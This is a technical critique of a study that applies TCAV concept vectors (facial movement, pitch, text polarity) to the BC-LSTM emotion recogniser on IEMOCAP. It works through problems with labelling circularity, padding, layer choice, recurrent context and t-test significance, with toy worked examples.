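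Such a correction should leave the emotional differences intact. *Emotional Voice Conversion* (2021) describes recordings in which women had higher voices than men within every emotion, but happy, surprised and angry speech was generally higher than neutral speech for both sexes. Estimating a speaker's usual pitch requires a balanced sample of their utterances. If an actor plays mostly angry scenes, their average pitch will be high and a shout will look ordinary. IEMOCAP has about 550 utterances per actor in the two sets combined, which should be enough to choose such a sample.

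Later work has not always made this correction. In *From Speech to Editable Concepts*, Zhang and Hain (2026) describe each utterance to a language model in words, including its pitch on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". They avoid circularity by measuring pitch with tools that were not trained on emotion labels. But they use the same boundaries between levels for all speakers in a dataset, so men will tend to fall into the lower levels. The language model also receives the speaker's predicted sex and can in principle adjust for this, while a single concept vector has no such additional input.

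### Word scores, sarcasm and "I'm fine"

TextBlob computes polarity from a word list. According to the blog post *How to calculate sentiment value in TextBlob library?*, which examines the source code, the list has 2,860 words, nearly all adjectives. TextBlob averages the scores of the words in a text that are on the list and ignores the rest. If a word has several meanings, it uses the average score across all of them, regardless of which one the speaker intended. If a negation such as "not" precedes a word, it multiplies that word's score by -0.5.

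Debian's *en-sentiment.xml*, a copy of the list, has six meanings of "fine". Five of them, including "satisfactory" and "free from impurities", score 0.5, and "thin" scores 0. The average is 0.42, and since "I'm" is not on the list, the sentence "I'm fine" also scores 0.42. "I'm glad" scores only slightly more, at 0.5. "I'm fine" gets the same score whether the speaker is relieved or is ending an argument by refusing to talk. "I'm not fine" scores -0.21, which is half the size of the score for "I'm fine", with the sign reversed.

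Sarcasm can produce even larger errors. "Great" averages 0.8 over its four meanings, and an exclamation mark multiplies that by 1.25, so a sarcastic "Great!" gets the maximum score of 1. The code detects one sign of irony, an exclamation mark in brackets, but transcribers are unlikely to type it. In a test reported in *Leveraging ChatGPT As Text Annotation Tool For Sentiment Analysis* (2023), TextBlob and another word-list program both scored a sarcastic text as positive, while ChatGPT recognised the sarcasm.

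A sarcastic "Great!" is a correct example if the concept is named "positive words", but an error if it is "positive sentiment", as Asokan and colleagues describe it. No program could reliably correct this error from the sentence alone, because the sarcasm is often in the delivery. *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)* (Castro, Hazarika and colleagues, 2019) lists a change of tone, a drawn-out syllable and a straight face among the signs of sarcasm.

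Sarcasm is probably rare enough that a few bad examples among 1,361 would only add some noise to the vector. Sentences with no listed word probably distort it more, because they score exactly 0. The list consists of adjectives that are common in product reviews (Jansen, 2018, *Hands-On Machine Learning for Algorithmic Trading*), and many lines of a quarrel contain none of them. Asokan and colleagues do not state a cut-off between positive and negative, so it is unclear how they classified these sentences.

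The emotions they list make this more worrying. They put neutral on the positive side and sad on the negative side, yet they observe that both kinds of utterance have a polarity of about 0, so wording can hardly separate the neutral examples from the sad ones. If the emotion labels helped decide which set an utterance joined, the polarity vector partly encodes the difference between neutral and sad, and is circular in the same way as the face vector.

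### Better labelling rules

The most useful change would be to give the positive and negative examples the same mix of emotions. A researcher could take the 100 happy clips with the most facial movement as positive examples and the 100 with the least as negative examples, and do the same for the other five labels. Each set would have 600 clips, and the emotion label could not help to separate the two sets.

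In the toy network, the positive examples are now the clips in which the face moves, (3, 1) and (0, 1), and the negative examples are (3, 0) and (0, 0). The vector becomes (0, 1). A step along it leaves the "happy" score unchanged, so the TCAV score falls from 1 to 0, which is correct because the network ignores the face.

This rule requires measuring the face. Software can estimate the intensity of each action unit, and IEMOCAP's motion capture data might serve as a check where available. The researcher should subtract the intensities measured on the same actor's resting face, since some people's brows are naturally low. It is best to leave out parted lips and a dropped jaw, which mostly reflect talking, and to build separate sets for single movements such as raised lip corners.

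Negative examples should resemble the positive ones in other respects too. Neutral speech makes a poor comparison because it differs from emotional speech in many ways. In the CREMA-D recordings, Zhang and Hain found that 37% of neutral utterances were in the fastest of five levels of speech rate, against 12% of disgusted ones. A vector that separates disgusted from neutral speech could therefore encode slowness rather than the intended concept. CREMA-D allows close matching because its actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotions. A researcher can pair a high-pitched reading of a sentence with a lower-pitched one by the same actor, ideally at a similar loudness. IEMOCAP's improvised scenes rarely repeat a sentence, but both examples can at least come from the same actor and conversation. Matching removes only the differences the researcher thought of, and a vector can still encode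 a second concept that usually accompanies the first.

For polarity, a simple improvement is to discard scores near 0 and keep only clearly positive and clearly negative wording. Sentences like "I'm fine" need human raters. Raters who judge wording should see only the transcript, while those who judge the speaker's attitude also need the recording. Neither group should see the emotion label. *SemEval-2014 Task 9* (2019), a competition in sentiment analysis, took a similar precaution with sarcastic tweets by removing the hashtag "#sarcasm" before annotators saw them. A language model would be cheaper than human raters, but it might guess the speaker's emotion from the text and base its rating on that, which hiding the label is meant to prevent.

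Strict rules leave fewer examples. Asokan and colleagues had only 620 positive examples for pitch under a loose rule, and requiring each one to be matched with another example that has the same actor, emotion and loudness would discard many of them. If a researcher has to relax one requirement, loudness is probably the safest, provided that they then call the concept "a raised voice" instead of "high pitch".

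## Fitting concept vectors to recurrent layers

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). They tested, for example, whether a network's score for "zebra" depends on stripes. They defined the method for feedforward layers, which process each picture separately, and left audio, video and other sequences to future work. Recurrent networks raise some additional problems because their activations at one moment also depend on other moments.

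### From activations to a TCAV score

The method has five steps:

1. Run the positive and negative examples through the trained network and record their activations at one layer.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations.
3. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. This is the concept vector, *v*.
4. For each input of the target class, calculate how the class score changes when the activation moves slightly along *v*.
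5. Report the share of inputs for which the score rises.

The right angle in step 3 follows from the classifier's weighted total, *w*·*a* + *b*, where *a* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant that replaces the threshold. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The total is zero on the boundary, so any two activations *a* and *a*′ on it satisfy *w*·*a* + *b* = 0 and *w*·*a*′ + *b* = 0. Subtracting one equation from the other gives *w*·(*a* − *a*′) = 0, so *w* is at right angles to any line within the boundary. Moving an activation along *w* raises the total fastest. Dividing *w* by its length gives *v* a length of 1, so a step covers the same distance for every concept.

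For step 4, let *h*(*a*) be the score for the target emotion that the rest of the network computes from the activation. Kim and colleagues use the logit, which is the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The conceptual sensitivity *S* is the change in the score per unit of movement along *v*:

*S* = [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] / ε, as the step ε shrinks to zero

For a very small step, *h*(*a* + ε*v*) is approximately *h*(*a*) + ε × (gradient · *v*). Substituting this into the formula gives *S* = gradient · *v*, so computing *S* requires only one gradient per input, without evaluating *h*(*a* + ε*v*).

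As an example, suppose the pitch vector is *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and the test covers four angry utterances.

| Utterance | Gradient of the "angry" score | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| B | (0, -1) | 0 − 0.8 | -0.8 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| D | (-1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 | 0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are above zero, so the TCAV score is 3/4, or 0.75.

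The score of 0.75 uses only the signs of the sensitivities, so it doesn't mean that pitch accounts for 75% of the network's decision. D counts as much as C, and B could be -80 without changing the score. The average sensitivity is 0.175, which suggests a weaker effect than 0.75 does. Kim and colleagues mention that researchers could use a measure that includes the size of the sensitivities.

A small change in the vector can also change the score a lot. If a second fit gave *v* = (0.8, 0.6), only 16 degrees away, D's sensitivity would become -0.2 and the TCAV score would fall to 1/2. This is one reason Kim and colleagues fit each vector many times, typically 500, with different negative examples.

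Fitting a linear classifier always produces a vector, even if the layer does not encode the concept. Kim and colleagues therefore measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples. They also sort pictures by how closely their activations align with the vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes. Researchers could check whether a pitch vector reflects the speaker's sex by listening to the utterances whose activations align best with it.

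### One row per utterance

BC-LSTM processes a whole video as a sequence of utterances, so a layer's activations form an array of *n* videos by *t* time steps by *f* features. Asokan and colleagues reshape this array into *n* × *t* rows of *f* numbers, one row per utterance. For example, two videos of three utterances each, with two features per utterance, become six rows of two numbers.

For convolutional layers, Kim and colleagues flattened everything the layer computes for a picture into one long list. The equivalent for video would be one row of six numbers for each of the two videos. That would not work for a concept such as high pitch, which can be present in one utterance and absent from the next. One row per utterance is the sensible choice because the emotion labels also apply to utterances.

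Reshaping changes only how the numbers are arranged, so each row still contains context from its neighbours. Suppose a layer's only feature is the utterance's own rise in pitch plus half the rise of each neighbour. Four consecutive utterances with rises of 0, 4, 0 and 0 semitones would give activations of 2, 4, 2 and 0. The first and third utterances have no rise in pitch, like the fourth, but their activations are higher because they are next to the second. A vector fitted to this layer would encode something like "a rise in pitch here or nearby".

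Context substantially affects the real network's predictions. Poria and colleagues compared BC-LSTM with a classifier that sees each utterance alone, using four of IEMOCAP's emotions. Adding context raised accuracy from 65.5% to 73.6% for text, from 47.0% to 53.2% for video and from 52.9% to 57.1% for audio. They also found that when an utterance's own sentiment is weak, the network's predictions are biased towards the surrounding utterances and are sometimes wrong as a result.

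In IEMOCAP, the neighbouring line often belongs to the other actor, and BC-LSTM has no information about who is speaking. The activation for a man's calm reply may therefore partly reflect the woman's raised voice in the line before. A pitch test on that activation would partly measure the network's response to her pitch.

The rows are also not independent, because they share context. Splitting them at random puts lines from the same conversation in both the training and test sets, so the linear classifier can get test rows right by recognising the conversation or the speaker. Keeping whole conversations out of the training set prevents it from recognising the conversation, and keeping out whole speakers prevents both. Asokan and colleagues report test accuracies but do not explain how they split the rows.

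Related rows also contain less information than the same number of independent rows. A standard approximation from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of independent rows by dividing the number of rows by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of rows per group and ρ is the correlation between rows in the same group. If the 620 high-pitched examples came from 20 conversations with 31 examples each, and the correlation were 0.1, they would contain about as much information as 155 independent examples. The real correlation is unknown, but Asokan and colleagues took their examples from the videos with the most utterances of the relevant emotions, which concentrates them in fewer conversations.

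### Empty steps in the face examples

The network processes videos in blocks of equal length, so programmers pad shorter videos with empty steps. *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis using Hierarchical Fusion with Context Modeling* (2018) uses dummy utterances made entirely of zeros as padding in a closely related network. Poria and colleagues describe the padding in BC-LSTM as "neutral utterances" and mask it during training so that it doesn't affect what the network learns.

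Even if padding is masked during training, the layer's output still has a row for every padded step. Anyone who reshapes that output for a concept test has to delete those rows. Asokan and colleagues do not mention doing so.

Their face sets have 2,200 examples each, which suggests that they did not. The BC-LSTM paper's code repository, *Attention-based multimodal fusion for sentiment analysis* (GitHub account soujanyaporia), pads IEMOCAP videos to 110 utterances, and 20 padded videos have exactly 2,200 steps. The negative examples are supposed to be neutral utterances, but *Modulated Fusion using Transformer for Linguistic-Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2020) reports only 1,708 in the whole database, so the 2,200 cannot all be different neutral utterances.

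The most likely explanation is that each face set contains every step of 20 videos, including empty steps and lines with other emotions. This is an inference, because Asokan and colleagues do not give their padded length and could have reached 2,200 by repeating examples. The explanation does not fit the pitch and polarity sets, whose counts are not multiples of 110.

*Beyond Text* (2026) reports 7,433 utterances with the six labels in 151 dialogues, or about 49 per dialogue. The counts in Asokan and colleagues give a lower total of 5,498, probably because they describe a version with four labels, for which Poria and colleagues give the same figures. Twenty dialogues of average length would contain about 985 labelled utterances, which would leave about 1,215 of the 2,200 steps empty. The true number of empty steps is probably lower, because Asokan and colleagues chose videos with many relevant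 utterances.

The effect of padding on the concept vector depends on whether the padding is in the positive or the negative set. Suppose a toy layer outputs two numbers. The first is 2 when someone is speaking and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when the face moves and 0 otherwise. An utterance with a moving face gives (2, 1), one with a still face gives (2, 0), and a padded step gives (0, 0). For simplicity, let the concept vector be the average positive activation minus the average negative activation.

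- Without padding, the difference is (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1), which correctly represents movement.
- If half of the negative examples are empty, their average is (1, 0) and the difference is (1, 1). The vector now points towards speech as much as towards movement.
- If half of both sets are empty, the difference is (1, 0.5) − (1, 0) = (0, 0.5). The direction is right, but no classifier can tell an empty positive example from an empty negative one, so its accuracy falls.

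Both face sets have 2,200 examples, so the last case is probably closest to what happened. It might contribute to the low classifier accuracies Asokan and colleagues report. Any difference in the amount of padding would also tilt the vector towards or away from speech. Deleting the empty rows before fitting avoids both problems and takes one line of code.

### Layers next to the output

Asokan and colleagues tried every layer and chose the LSTM layer in each unimodal branch and the dense layer in the fused part because these "gave the best results". They do not explain what made a result better. The dense layer is also an awkward choice mathematically.

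In BC-LSTM the output of the dense layer goes straight to the final layer, which computes each emotion's raw score as a weighted sum, *h*(*a*) = *w*·*a* + *b*, where *w* contains the network's own weights for that emotion, not the concept classifier's. The gradient of this score is always *w*, so the sensitivity *w*·*v* is the same for every utterance. The TCAV score, which is the fraction of utterances in the class with positive sensitivity, is therefore 1 if *w*·*v* is positive and 0 otherwise. In the worked example, if all four utterances had the gradient (1, 0), all four sensitivities would be 0.6 and the score would be 1.

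Some of the scores that Asokan and colleagues report for this layer are fractions such as 0.843. They fitted each concept vector 30 times, but averaging does not explain these fractions, because the average of 30 zeros and ones is a multiple of 1/30, such as 0.833 or 0.867. They probably calculated a different gradient, and there are at least two candidates.

They may have recorded the dense layer's activations too early, before applying ReLU, the function Poria and colleagues use on this layer to replace negative numbers with zero. At that point, the gradient for each number is the corresponding weight if the number is positive for that utterance and zero if it is negative, so the sensitivity can vary between utterances.

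The other possibility is that they used the gradient of the probability instead of the raw score. The network converts its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The logarithm of the probability *p*ₖ of emotion *k* is therefore

ln *p*ₖ = *h*ₖ − ln(*e*^*h*₁ + *e*^*h*₂ + …)

Let *s*ⱼ be the amount by which a unit step along *v* raises the raw score of emotion *j*. In the dense layer this is the same for every utterance. Taking the derivative of both sides along *v* and multiplying by *p*ₖ gives

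sensitivity of *p*ₖ = *p*ₖ × (*s*ₖ − average of all *s*ⱼ, weighted by the probabilities *p*ⱼ)

A step raises the probability of an emotion only if it raises that emotion's raw score by more than the weighted average change across all emotions. The weights differ between utterances, so the same step can raise the probability in one utterance and lower it in another. For example, suppose a step along the pitch vector changes the raw scores by 1 for "angry", 2 for "frustrated" and -2 for "sad". The probability of "angry" rises if the weighted average is below 1 and falls if it is above 1.

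| Probabilities (angry, frustrated, sad) | Weighted average | Sensitivity of the "angry" probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 × (1 − 1.1) = -0.05 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | -0.1 | 0.5 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.55 |

The raw "angry" score rises by the same amount in both utterances. But the probability of "angry" falls in the first, because the "frustrated" score is already high there and rises more.

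Even with probabilities, only some emotions can have fractional TCAV scores. The emotion whose raw score rises most always rises more than the weighted average, so its TCAV score is 1, and the emotion whose raw score rises least always gets 0. In a network with only two emotions, both scores would be 0 or 1. The scores of any emotions in between can vary, and they depend partly on which other emotions are included. Asokan and colleagues define the gradient only as "the derivative of the activation", so it is unclear whether they used raw scores or probabilities.

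Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove the result about raw scores and use it to speed up concept tests. At the penultimate layer, one multiplication of *w* and *v* replaces computing a gradient for every input. In their measurements, this cut the running time by 13% to 32%. They also propose using the penultimate layer in place of the few layers before it, which is justified only if those layers give similar scores.

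To check this, they compared layers in three image networks and the language model RoBERTa on five datasets. They measured agreement as 1 minus the average difference between two layers' TCAV scores, so identical scores give a value of 1. If the penultimate layer's scores are all 0 or 1, a layer that always gave an uninformative score of 0.5 would have an agreement of 0.5 with it.

They also compared two ways of finding the concept vector. A support vector machine (SVM), the usual choice, sets its boundary using the examples closest to that boundary. SignalCAV instead subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one, as in the padding example. Agreement with the penultimate layer exceeded 0.75 in 45 of the 60 combinations of image network, dataset and layer with SignalCAV, compared with 35 with the SVM. For RoBERTa, agreement was 1.000 at all five layers with SignalCAV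 but 0.44 to 0.70 with the SVM, so much of the disagreement between layers came from the fitting method.

There are large exceptions. On a dataset of celebrity faces, one layer of the DenseNet network had an agreement of only 0.200 with the penultimate layer, even though it came directly before it, so the two mostly gave opposite answers. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, SignalCAV often did worse than the SVM, and Aslam and colleagues recommend the SVM for such complex data. They did not test recurrent networks. A layer before BC-LSTM's fused recurrent network might differ more from the penultimate layer, because the recurrent network between them adds context.

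SignalCAV's vectors also varied less between fits in most comparisons, but a stable vector can still be wrong. For example, any imbalance between men and women in the pitch sets would affect the vector in every fit.

For the fused dense layer of an emotion classifier, reporting *w*·*v* for each emotion, along with its spread across refits, would be more informative than reporting an average TCAV score. The average is easy to misread. If calculated from raw scores, an average of 0.9 over 30 fitted vectors means that *w*·*v* was positive for 27 of them, not that 90% of the utterances respond to the concept.

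### Concepts that unfold over time

The fullest treatment of TCAV for recurrent networks comes from medicine. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, studied a network that reads a hospital patient's records hour by hour and estimates the risk of acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. A medical concept such as an infection develops over many hours, much as an argument develops over many utterances, so they had to decide which moments should represent it. They first marked the start and end of a time window in which the concept appears, and then compared three ways of sampling it:

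- **The end point.** The examples are the activations at the end of the window. For an argument, this might be the final shout.
- **Every step.** The examples are the activations at all the steps in the window, which treats each line of the argument as an example.
- **The change.** Each example is the activation at the end minus the activation at the start, so the vector represents the shift from calm to shouting.

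Asokan and colleagues treated each utterance as a separate example, which amounts to using single-step windows. Such windows suit pitch, but they cannot represent a concept such as "getting louder" unless the recurrent layer has already encoded the change in a single activation.

Mincu and colleagues also measure a concept's presence separately from its influence. Presence is how closely the concept vector aligns with the activation or, in the version they used throughout, with the change in activation over a fixed period. Influence is the conceptual sensitivity, calculated at every time step. If a network detects a concept but its output barely depends on it, presence is high and influence is near zero. Influence can also be high when the concept is absent, because it measures how the output would change if the activation moved towards the concept. A TCAV score does not measure presence,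 so a high score for pitch in the class "angry" does not show that the angry utterances were high-pitched.

#### A test with artificial data

Mincu and colleagues first tested their measures on data for which they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 series of 100 time steps, each with ten features of random noise. Each of two concepts could appear at a random moment, add a regular wave to its own five features and switch on its own label. A three-layer LSTM learned to predict the two labels with 95% accuracy. The network should therefore rely on each concept only when predicting that concept's label.

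The table gives the accuracy of the linear classifiers for both concepts and all three layers. The new series include time steps outside the sampled window.

| Sampling | Held-out examples | New series, all time steps |
|---|---|---|
| End point | 85–95% | 83–93% |
| Every step | 89–93% | 87–91% |
| Change | 70–76% | 76–84% |

The change vectors were the least accurate, and some were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Presence switched from negative to positive when a concept appeared. Only the first concept had an influence clearly different from zero on the first label, and only the second concept did on the second label. The method therefore works on a recurrent network in a simple case. But the two concepts shared no features and occurred independently, while pitch and loudness tend to rise together in speech. The published code can generate overlapping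 concepts, which would match emotional speech more closely, but Mincu and colleagues did not report testing the method on them.

#### Kidney injury, drugs and sex

The medical network used intensive-care records from 47,296 patients, divided into training, validation and test groups. It predicts a higher risk for a random hour before a kidney injury than for a random other hour about 80% of the time.

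Mincu and colleagues matched the positive and negative examples. Both groups had the same number of patients, and the controls were similar in age, sex, length of stay, time until kidney injury and outcome (whether the patient died in hospital). An algorithm found the pairing of patients with the smallest total difference. They also took about ten time steps from each patient so that long hospital stays did not dominate. For the concept of taking anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs), which can damage the kidneys, patients in both groups later developed a kidney injury, but only one group had received the drugs. In emotion recognition, the equivalent would be comparing high-pitched angry utterances with low-pitched angry ones.

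The accuracies below are for vectors fitted to the last 24 hours before the injury.

| Concept | Accuracy in layers 1, 2 and 3 | Influence on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 89%, 82%, 76% | Positive throughout |
| NSAIDs | 80%, 66%, 60% | Small and unclear |
| Antibiotics (a sign of infection) | 61%, 65%, 63% | Present |
| Sex | 49%, 50%, 51% | No significant vector |

The kidney injury concept was deliberately circular, because the network's task was to predict kidney injury. Mincu and colleagues expected the concept to have a positive influence and used it only to check that the method worked on real data. Asokan and colleagues' face concept is circular in the same way.

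The choice of window also mattered for the kidney injury concept. On the sampled hour, end-point vectors were 81% to 91% accurate. When Mincu and colleagues applied them to all the hours of new patients who developed an injury, accuracy fell to about 30%. This overstates the fall, because they counted every hour of these patients' stays as a positive example, including hours when the kidneys still worked normally. Still, vectors fitted to every step in the last 24 hours generalised better, so a vector fitted only to the climax of an argument may not detect the lines that lead up to it.

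The painkiller result shows why it helps to test separately whether a layer contains information about a concept and whether that concept affects the prediction. The first layer clearly contained information about the drugs, since the linear classifier was 80% accurate, but moving along the vector hardly changed the predicted risk. Mincu and colleagues could not tell whether the network made little use of the drugs or the vector failed to represent them properly. The classifier's accuracy also fell from layer to layer, which is consistent with the network gradually discarding information it does not need.

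In one patient's records, alignment with the antibiotics vector rose close to the kidney injury, not when the antibiotics were given, so the vector did not simply detect the drugs. It may have captured the infection or the patient's decline, and a clinician would need to examine the records to find out which. A pitch vector in a recurrent layer could similarly respond to a quarrel building up rather than to the pitch of a single line.

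Mincu and colleagues found no significant vector for sex, which was not among the network's inputs. They caution that this does not prove the network ignores sex, because the patients may have been too varied or the time window may have been wrong. The same test would be useful for BC-LSTM, whose audio features make sex much easier to infer. If a vector for the speaker's sex pointed in nearly the same direction as the pitch vector, the pitch scores would be hard to trust.

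#### Remaining problems with time

The influence measure can be misleadingly small when a prediction is very confident. Mincu and colleagues take the gradient of the probability, which for a yes-or-no prediction equals the gradient of the raw score multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). This multiplier is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so influence appears large while the prediction is shifting between yes and no and almost vanishes once it is confident. The multiplier is never negative, so it does not affect a TCAV score, but it affects any average of the sensitivities.

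They also warn that researchers may keep adjusting the examples, window or method until the concept they expect appears. Asokan and colleagues took this risk when they chose the layers with the best results. Choosing the layers on one set of conversations and reporting the scores on another would reduce it.

Neither study measures how a concept at one moment affects a prediction at another. Mincu and colleagues measure the sensitivity of the prediction at each time step to the activation at the same step. In BC-LSTM, the output of the audio branch passes through the fused recurrent network, so a shout in the third utterance can change the label of the fifth. A video of 110 steps has 12,100 activation-label pairs, and a same-step test covers only 110. Mincu and colleagues suggest Temporal Integrated Gradients, a method for explaining why a predicted risk has risen over time, as a starting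 point for covering the rest.

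## Sensitivity scores across modalities and target emotions

Asokan and colleagues fitted a face vector in the network's video branch, a pitch vector in its audio branch and a polarity vector in its text branch, then fitted all three again in the fused dense layer. Testing each of these six vectors against six target emotions gives 36 TCAV scores.

### Scores by concept and layer

Asokan and colleagues give exact numbers for six pitch scores and show the others in bar charts, which they describe in words. The table combines the numbers with the descriptions.

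| Concept | Layer | Higher scores | Lower scores | Significant for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Video | happy, excited | sad, angry, frustrated | all six |
| Face | Fused | happy, sad | neutral, angry, excited, frustrated | all six |
| Pitch | Audio | angry (0.865), frustrated (0.726) | happy, sad, neutral, excited | all six |
| Pitch | Fused | happy (0.843), sad (1), neutral (0.988), frustrated (0.875) | angry, excited (implied) | happy, sad, angry, frustrated |
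| Polarity | Text | happy, angry, excited, frustrated | sad, neutral | all six |
| Polarity | Fused | happy, sad, frustrated | neutral | happy, angry |

The audio layer gives the most intuitive result. On average, a step towards high pitch raises the "angry" score for 86.5% of angry utterances and the "frustrated" score for 72.6% of frustrated ones. Asokan and colleagues also expected a high sensitivity score for excitement, but did not find one. At the fused layer, the highest sensitivity scores they report are for sad and neutral, the two emotions they had associated with low pitch.

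The face scores in the video layer also only partly fit their expectations. They write that the lower scores for sad, angry and frustrated confirm the link between arousal and facial movement. But they also give anger as an example of a high-arousal emotion, so its low score counts against the link. In the sentence after that claim, they list frustrated among the emotions that do not fit.

In the text layer, the polarity scores for "angry" and "frustrated" are surprisingly high. Asokan and colleagues define polarity as the direction of sentiment, with a vector that points from negative to positive wording. A high score for "angry" therefore means that more positive wording increases the network's output for "angry" on most angry utterances. Under this definition, both scores should be low. Asokan and colleagues call the result expected because emotional phrases carry stronger sentiment than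 neutral ones, but that explanation would make sense only if the concept were the strength of sentiment.

They also tend to treat a low score as a weak influence, but *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) interprets a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, 0.5 as neutral and 0 as mostly negative. A fused polarity score close to 0 for neutral may mean that positive wording lowers the model's "neutral" score for nearly every neutral utterance, a very consistent effect. It could also mean that the sensitivities are exactly zero, because TCAV counts only positive ones. The average sensitivity would distinguish the two cases.

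At the fused layer, all three concepts score high for both happy and sad, possibly because their vectors point in similar directions. Their sets of positive examples overlap, since each includes happy and excited utterances. Asokan and colleagues do not report the angles between the vectors, which would show whether they represent three concepts or mostly one.

The classifiers behind the vectors were not very accurate. Asokan and colleagues attribute this to the use of linear classifiers. They may be right, and training a nonlinear classifier on the same activations would be an easy test. If it did much better, the layer would contain the concept in a form that no single direction captures. If it did no better, the problem would more likely be the labels or the layer. The baselines also differ between concepts. Always choosing the larger set gives an accuracy of 50% for the face concept,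 63% for polarity and 73% for pitch, so 70% would be modest for the face concept and below the baseline for pitch.

### Thirty refits and fifty random vectors

Any set of examples produces a vector, so a TCAV score needs to be compared with scores from random vectors. Asokan and colleagues fitted each concept vector 30 times to account for variation in the classifier's starting point and in the preprocessing of the examples. For each layer, they also fitted 50 random vectors by randomly labelling activations from the training set as positive or negative.

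They compared the scores with a two-tailed t-test, which detects unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. The test divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference, estimated from how much the individual scores vary. At their significance level of 0.05, it rejects the hypothesis of equal averages only if a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time when the true averages are equal. They considered a concept significant for an emotion if the test rejected equality in 40 of the 50 comparisons.

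All 18 combinations of concept and emotion passed at the unimodal layers, and 12 of 18 passed at the fused layer. Several statements in the paper do not match these results:

- It concludes that "no single concept" is significant for all the emotions, but the face concept passed for all six at both layers.
- It says that face and pitch matter more than polarity for sad, neutral, excited and frustrated utterances at the fused layer. Pitch failed there for neutral and excited.
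- It describes the fused polarity score for angry as negligible and, in the same sentence, as significant. Both can be true only if the score is close to 0 and differs from the random scores, and then the effect may be strongly negative.

The rule of 40 out of 50 is also easy to satisfy. Asokan and colleagues do not explain how one random vector gives a distribution of scores, but suppose they refitted each random vector 30 times too, and that the scores from refitting have a standard deviation of only about 0.02. The standard error of the difference between two averages is then 0.02 × √(2/30), or about 0.005, and the test rejects equality whenever the averages differ by more than about 0.01. If the scores of the 50 random vectors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, nearly all of them will differ from the concept's score by more than that.

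If another random vector has a score of 0.6, only about one of the 50 others will have a score between 0.59 and 0.61, so about 49 comparisons will reject equality and the meaningless vector will count as significant. In this example, the test detects that two vectors give different scores but does not show that the concept's score is unusual for a random vector.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found a similar problem in an image network. They chose concepts that seemed irrelevant to a class, such as texture for great white sharks and colour for aprons. TCAV with a t-test gave a significant result in every case. They concluded that the t-test underestimates how widely the scores of random vectors vary, partly because those scores are not normally distributed.

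They recommend a permutation test. It repeatedly shuffles the labels of the concept examples, refits the vector each time, and counts how often a shuffled vector gives a score at least as far from neutral as the real one. With TCAV's sensitivities, this reduced the rate of apparent false positives for sharks from 100% to 60%. With their own measure, the actual change in the output after a step of fixed size, the rate was 13%, and it fell to 0% after they corrected for the number of tests. They could not be sure that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so some of these positives may be real. Asokan and colleagues cite this work but use the t-test.

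### How a score of 0.988 can be insignificant

Pitch scored 0.988 for neutral utterances at the fused layer but failed the test. A score this high can fail because the test compares it with the scores of random vectors, which can also be extreme. In a layer next to the output, the gradient may vary little between utterances, which pushes every vector's score towards 0 or 1. Pfau and colleagues also found that scores in their image network became more extreme in layers closer to the output.

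For example, suppose 20 of the 50 random vectors score about 0.99, another 20 score about 0.01, and ten fall in between. The first 20 are too close to pitch's score of 0.988 for the test to reject equality, so it can reject at most 30 comparisons and pitch fails. A score of 0.6 would differ from nearly all the random scores and pass. A middling score can therefore pass under this rule when an extreme one fails.

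This may explain why significance declined after fusion. Asokan and colleagues report very high, high or negligible scores for at least four of the six failures: pitch for neutral, and polarity for sad, frustrated and neutral. The network may use these concepts as much as before, while the random vectors' scores have become more extreme.

The pitch score of 1 for sad is harder to explain, because it passed the test. Random labels should produce a vector and its opposite equally often, so about as many random scores should be near 1 as near 0. If every random score were 0 or 1, a concept with a score of 1 would differ from about 25 of the 50, and the probability of it differing from at least 40 would be about 1 in 84,000. Perhaps the random scores for sad were less extreme than those for neutral. The software may also have handled ties oddly, because when both sets of scores are always exactly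 1, the t-test divides zero by zero and the outcome depends on how the program counts an undefined result.

### Dependent refits and 36 tests

A t-test assumes that the scores within each group are independent, but scores from 30 refits to the same examples are not, because every refit uses the same actors, conversations and labelling errors. Refitting measures how much the fitting procedure varies, while readers want to know whether other examples of high pitch would give the same result.

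The difference can be large. Suppose a concept's average score exceeds the neutral value by 0.1. If the scores from the 30 refits have a standard deviation of 0.02, the uncertainty in their average is 0.02/√30, or about 0.004, and the effect is 27 times its uncertainty. If the scores for vectors from five separate groups of actors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.2/√5, or about 0.09. The same effect is only 1.1 times its uncertainty and could easily be chance.

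Kim and colleagues reduced this dependence by changing the negative examples for each of their roughly 500 refits. They tested whether the average score differed from 0.5 and halved the significance threshold because they made two comparisons. Even with different negative examples, a researcher can make a very small effect significant by refitting the classifier more times. With a standard deviation of 0.2, an average score of 0.53 is not significant after 30 runs (*t* = 0.8) but is significant after 500 (*t* = 3.4).

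*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a later version of this comparison. It fits 30 vectors per concept, each with a different random set, and compares them with random vectors using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. The significance threshold is a stricter 0.01, and the neutral value is the random vectors' average score instead of an assumed 0.5.

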